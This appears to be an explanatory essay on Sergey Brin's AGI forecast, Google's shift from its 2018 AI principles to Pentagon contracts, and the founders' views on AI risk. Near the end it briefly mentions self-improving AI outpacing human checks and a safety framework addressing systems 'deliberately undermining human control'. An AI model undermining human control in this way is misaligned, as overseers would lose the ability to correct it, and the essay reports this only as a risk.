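Brin gave his own definition of AGI on 3 June 2026, in a question-and-answer session at AGI House, a Silicon Valley gathering place for AI developers. To him, it meant that "the AI can actually improve itself", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Sergey Brin Sees A Path To AGI But Not Beyond It*. He said other people meant AI that can do anything a person can do, and that they were probably "more correct". That definition would require AI to understand and act in the physical world. Brin said he had not had much time for Google's newest video model because he was deep in the "self-improvement game".

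He guessed that something close to the Transformer could become AGI. When asked what would come afterwards, he had no answer and said anyone who did would have "a fantastic company". The partial transcript and summary on CEOInterviews.AI, *Sergey Brin* (2026), also record him conceding that Google had been late to focus on coding. He called himself a "rabble rouser" who pushed Kavukcuoglu and the Gemini team, but said people exaggerated his effect on Gemini's progress.

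By May 2026, Hassabis had moved somewhat closer to Brin's date. He still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now considered 2029 possible, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). He had just told the I/O audience that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", and he admitted choosing provocative words to make governments and economists prepare. He described progress so far as "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents made engineers much more productive. He also told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that AGI would have to understand the physical world.

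### How the forecast could turn out

Brin expects AGI by the end of 2029. He almost certainly means more than the loosest version of his definition, in which AI helps to build better AI. AI met that standard before the end of 2026, yet in June 2026 he was still discussing AGI as something in the future. A stricter version would require AI to choose research directions, run the experiments and produce better successors with little human help. Google was well short of this in October 2026, when people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of its code changes. If that is still roughly true at the end of 2029, Brin will have been wrong under the stricter version.

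Under the more common definition, AI would have to match people at most mental tasks. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said AGI had already arrived when the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Latent Space reported. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. If Brockman is right, AGI arrived by the date Brin predicted, but Gemini did not get there first, which Brin had hoped it would.

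There is good reason to doubt Brockman. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of OpenAI's model, averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on first attempts and miss the key findings. Epoch AI's work is only a small sample of what people do, but a system that matched most people at most mental tasks should have met the standard on some of it. Three more years of progress could easily close the gap, so Brin's forecast looks plausible on this definition.

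Hassabis's definition is the hardest to meet. A high score on FrontierMath means that a model can solve hard problems set by people, but Hassabis found in 2025 that AI still lacked the ability to propose new conjectures and theories. AGI would also need that kind of originality across many fields, without the obvious flaws he saw in the chatbots of 2025. This standard makes "before 2030" a much riskier prediction. If AGI must do everything a person can do, including physical work, robots would also have to improve a great deal by then.

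## What have the founders said about AI risk and military use?

Brin defended working with armed forces in May 2018, while Google's staff were protesting against a Pentagon contract. Few of his comments on military AI since then are public, though Google has dropped its pledge not to build weapons and has supplied Gemini to the Pentagon. Page's views on the dangers of AI are known mostly through Elon Musk, who quarrelled with him over the subject.

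### Project Maven and the 2018 principles

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google worked on it through another contractor, ECS Federal, which helped hide its involvement. The Intercept (2018) reported that executives played down the work as a $9 million contract while the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year. More than 4,600 employees signed a petition against it, according to TechSpot, and some resigned.

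Fortune (2018), citing The New York Times, reported on 30 May that Brin had replied to the staff the week before. He reportedly told them that it would be better for the world if militaries worked with Google and not just with traditional defence contractors. He also reportedly said that he understood the controversy and had discussed it at length with Page and Pichai. The Times paraphrased him from the accounts of two employees, so his exact words are not public.

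Google announced at the start of June that it would not renew the contract, and a few days later it published its AI Principles. Google set out seven objectives and four kinds of AI it would not pursue, including weapons and some surveillance. The weapons clause covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. Google could still do other military work, and it promised to continue with cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

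Maven continued without Google, and by September 2026 the software company Palantir was supplying the Pentagon's Maven system, whose users had access to models from OpenAI and xAI, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). This supports Brin's assumption that the military would get the technology from someone. His claim that Google's involvement would make the outcome better is harder to test, and the best evidence on it is the contract Google signed in 2026.

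### The rewrite of February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the seven objectives and four prohibitions with three broad principles, which it called bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The table compares the 2018 commitments with the closest wording in Google's *Our AI Principles*.

| 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|
| No technologies likely to cause overall harm; where there is a material risk, proceed only if the benefits substantially outweigh it | Develop AI where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks |
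| No weapons or other technologies mainly meant to injure people | No equivalent |
| No surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | No equivalent, only a general commitment to privacy and security |
| No technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Human oversight and due diligence to align with international law and human rights |
| Human direction and control, with opportunities for feedback and appeal | "Appropriate human oversight" and feedback mechanisms, with no mention of appeal |
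| Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias | Use testing and safeguards to avoid unfair bias |
| Notice, consent and control over the use of data | Promote privacy and security, and respect intellectual property |
| Judge likely uses by their purpose, uniqueness and scale, and by how far Google is involved | No such list |

Google was already weighing benefits against risks in 2018, but it had ruled out some uses in advance. Since 2025, it has been free to consider weapons contracts on the same basis as other contracts.

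Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's reasons in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and bodies such as the G7 had since published frameworks of their own. They also described a global competition for AI leadership. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security".

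Only the argument about competition is relevant to weapons. The spread of AI and the existence of other frameworks might justify updating the principles, but not dropping a ban. Hassabis and Manyika did not mention weapons or surveillance, so readers had to compare the two versions to find out what Google had removed.

The announcement did not mention Brin either, and there is no traceable remark by him about dropping the pledges. His memo to Gemini staff three weeks later complained about filters, but it concerned the company's products and was probably not a comment on weapons.

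### Brin's message about the UN report

Brin did comment that summer on a report about Google's work for Israel. In the UN Human Rights Council's *From Economy of Occupation to Economy of Genocide* (2025), Francesca Albanese, the special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, accused Alphabet and other companies of profiting from genocide in Gaza. She pointed to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that Israel awarded to Google and Amazon in 2021. She wrote that Google, Amazon and Microsoft gave Israel "virtually government-wide access" to their cloud and AI technologies, and that the Nimbus companies helped when the military's own cloud overloaded in October 2023.

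Google DeepMind employees were debating the report in an internal chat forum with nearly 2,500 members when Brin joined in. The Forward's *Google’s Sergey Brin derides UN as ‘transparently antisemitic’ in company chat* dates this to Saturday 5 July. Brin wrote that applying the word genocide to Gaza was "deeply offensive" to many Jews who had lived through real genocides. He also advised being careful about citing "transparently antisemitic organizations like the UN".

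The Washington Post obtained screenshots of Brin's message and checked them with a current member of the forum, according to The Times of Israel's *Google co-founder decries ‘antisemitic’ UN for report on tech aid to Gaza* (2025). A spokesperson for Brin told The Washington Post that he had been responding to a discussion that cited "a plainly biased and misleading report". Brin is Jewish, and his family left the Soviet Union when he was six to escape antisemitism. One employee said the message confused some colleagues and upset others, The Jerusalem Post reported.

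Pro-Israel groups and the US government had accused Albanese of antisemitism, but Brin accused the UN as a whole. A spokesperson for the UN Secretary-General said the Human Rights Council, which oversees Albanese's mandate, operates "fully independently" of him. Brin objected to the word "genocide" and to the UN as a source. He did not address what Albanese had written about Google's services in the quoted messages, so the messages are poor evidence of which military contracts he would accept.

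### Google's military work in late 2026

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", according to documents The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

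Gemini also powered GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work, from its launch in December 2025. The platform had 80,000 users at first and 1.5 million a day by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). Google lost its early lead there on 31 August, when the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

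Google's most disputed agreement, which became public in late April 2026, covers classified networks. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives two accounts of its terms. The Information reported that it permits any lawful government purpose, while the BBC reported limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, including a requirement for appropriate human oversight when selecting targets. Both accounts could be true if the limits are not binding, as Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned over the deal, maintains. Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) says that the contract uses the words "should not" and that its terms are weaker than OpenAI's. Turner campaigned against the agreement, and the full contract is not public.

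More than 600 employees had signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. A Google director resigned in June, saying that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). In October the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch left, and so did Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had stopped work the day after the deal became public. Liguori told Biddle (2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*) that she objected to Google's contracts with both the United States and Israel. The classified work had not stopped by late October.

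### The argument over the change

TechSpot reported that Hassabis told a DeepMind town hall in January 2026 that Google was right to help elected governments with work such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. This is a weak defence of the rewrite of Google's AI principles, because the 2018 version expressly allowed cybersecurity work for the military. A better defence is that authoritarian states will put AI into weapons whatever Google does, and democracies would be at a disadvantage if their best laboratories refused to help.

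Turner grants all of that for the sake of argument but replies that Google could still agree to some uses and refuse others. He wrote a 25-page proposal that would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control, and the profiling of people who are not specific targets, while allowing systems such as missile defence. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, but Turner never received their assessment.

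The Pentagon might not have agreed to such terms. Anthropic had insisted on limits covering mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for "all lawful purposes". When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. Google had reason to fear the same treatment. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Vincent and other reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake and that he wanted several suppliers. If the Pentagon could replace any one company, Google had less power to set terms, and the country's defence depended less on Google agreeing.

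Critics outside the company doubted that the new principles would restrain it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American civil-liberties group, objected to their vagueness in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025). Human Rights Watch argued that the reversal showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law. In a letter released by Senator Markey's office (2025), members of Congress told Pichai that Google had seemingly reversed a key promise.

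Google responds that it reviews public-sector contracts against its principles and acceptable-use policies, and that staff have channels for raising concerns. Turner lends this some support by acknowledging that an ethics review apparently led Google to stop bidding for a drone contract.

On a classified network, however, Google may never learn what the Pentagon does with Gemini. It can refuse a contract that is obviously for a weapon, but it can't weigh the benefits and risks of uses it doesn't know about. Kirsch told the BBC that the company's oversight of military and classified work was neither meaningful nor sufficient. This lack of information is the most convincing objection to the 2025 principles, which depend on Google weighing benefits against risks. It also counts against Brin's 2018 claim that militaries would do better with Google involved, and if Turner is right about the contract,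 Google's involvement has added little restraint.

Staff also have less power to object than they did in 2018. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune (2026) that layoffs and cost-cutting had reduced employees' leverage across the industry. The founders still have plenty of leverage through their voting control of Alphabet, but it is unclear whether either took a position on the Pentagon deal. Turner's efforts inside Google centred on Pichai, Hassabis and Jeff Dean.

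### Brin and Page on the wider risks

Brin wrote about AI's risks in Alphabet's annual founders' letter in April 2018. He called the revival of AI "the most significant development in computing in my lifetime". He asked how AI would affect jobs, how it might manipulate people, and whether the systems would be understandable, fair and safe. He wrote that safety concerns ranged from science-fiction fears about sentient machines to practical problems such as checking the performance of self-driving cars. He was optimistic, but wrote that the technology called for "deep responsibility, care, and humility".

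In the letter, Brin mostly raised questions without answering them, and he did not discuss military use, although thousands of employees had already signed the protest against Maven. In the 2025 memo, one of his best-known statements since his return, he treated self-improving AI as the route to AGI and a reason to hurry. Some safety researchers consider self-improvement dangerous because people might lose control of systems that improve faster than anyone can check them. On the day Google rewrote its AI Principles, it also updated its Frontier Safety Framework to address the risk of an autonomous system "deliberately undermining human control". This company policy doesn't show how much weight Brin personally gives the risk.

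Page reportedly argued with Musk about whether it would matter if machines replaced people. Musk has said in interviews and to the biographer Walter Isaacson that Page was not taking AI safety seriously enough and called him a "speciesist" for putting humans first. Musk says the disagreement was one of his reasons for helping to found OpenAI in 2015.

This is Musk's account of a private quarrel, and he has an interest in it. It presents him as humanity's defender in the story of OpenAI's founding, and his own company now competes with Google. Page has not offered a comparable account.

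The physicist Max Tegmark also witnessed an argument between Page and Musk, at a party in Napa Valley, and described it in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. He too recalled the word "speciesist". Tegmark is not neutral, since he campaigns on AI risk and has received research money from Musk for that work, but his account presents Page's position as more considered. Tegmark recalled that Page saw digital life as the natural next step in evolution and believed the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. Page also worried that excessive fear of AI could delay those benefits or lead to a military takeover of the technology.

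If Tegmark's memory is accurate, Page had thought about the risks and disagreed with Musk about what was worth protecting. He also saw military control of AI as a danger years before Google signed its agreement for classified networks. Both accounts describe conversations from about a decade ago, and Page may have changed his mind since.
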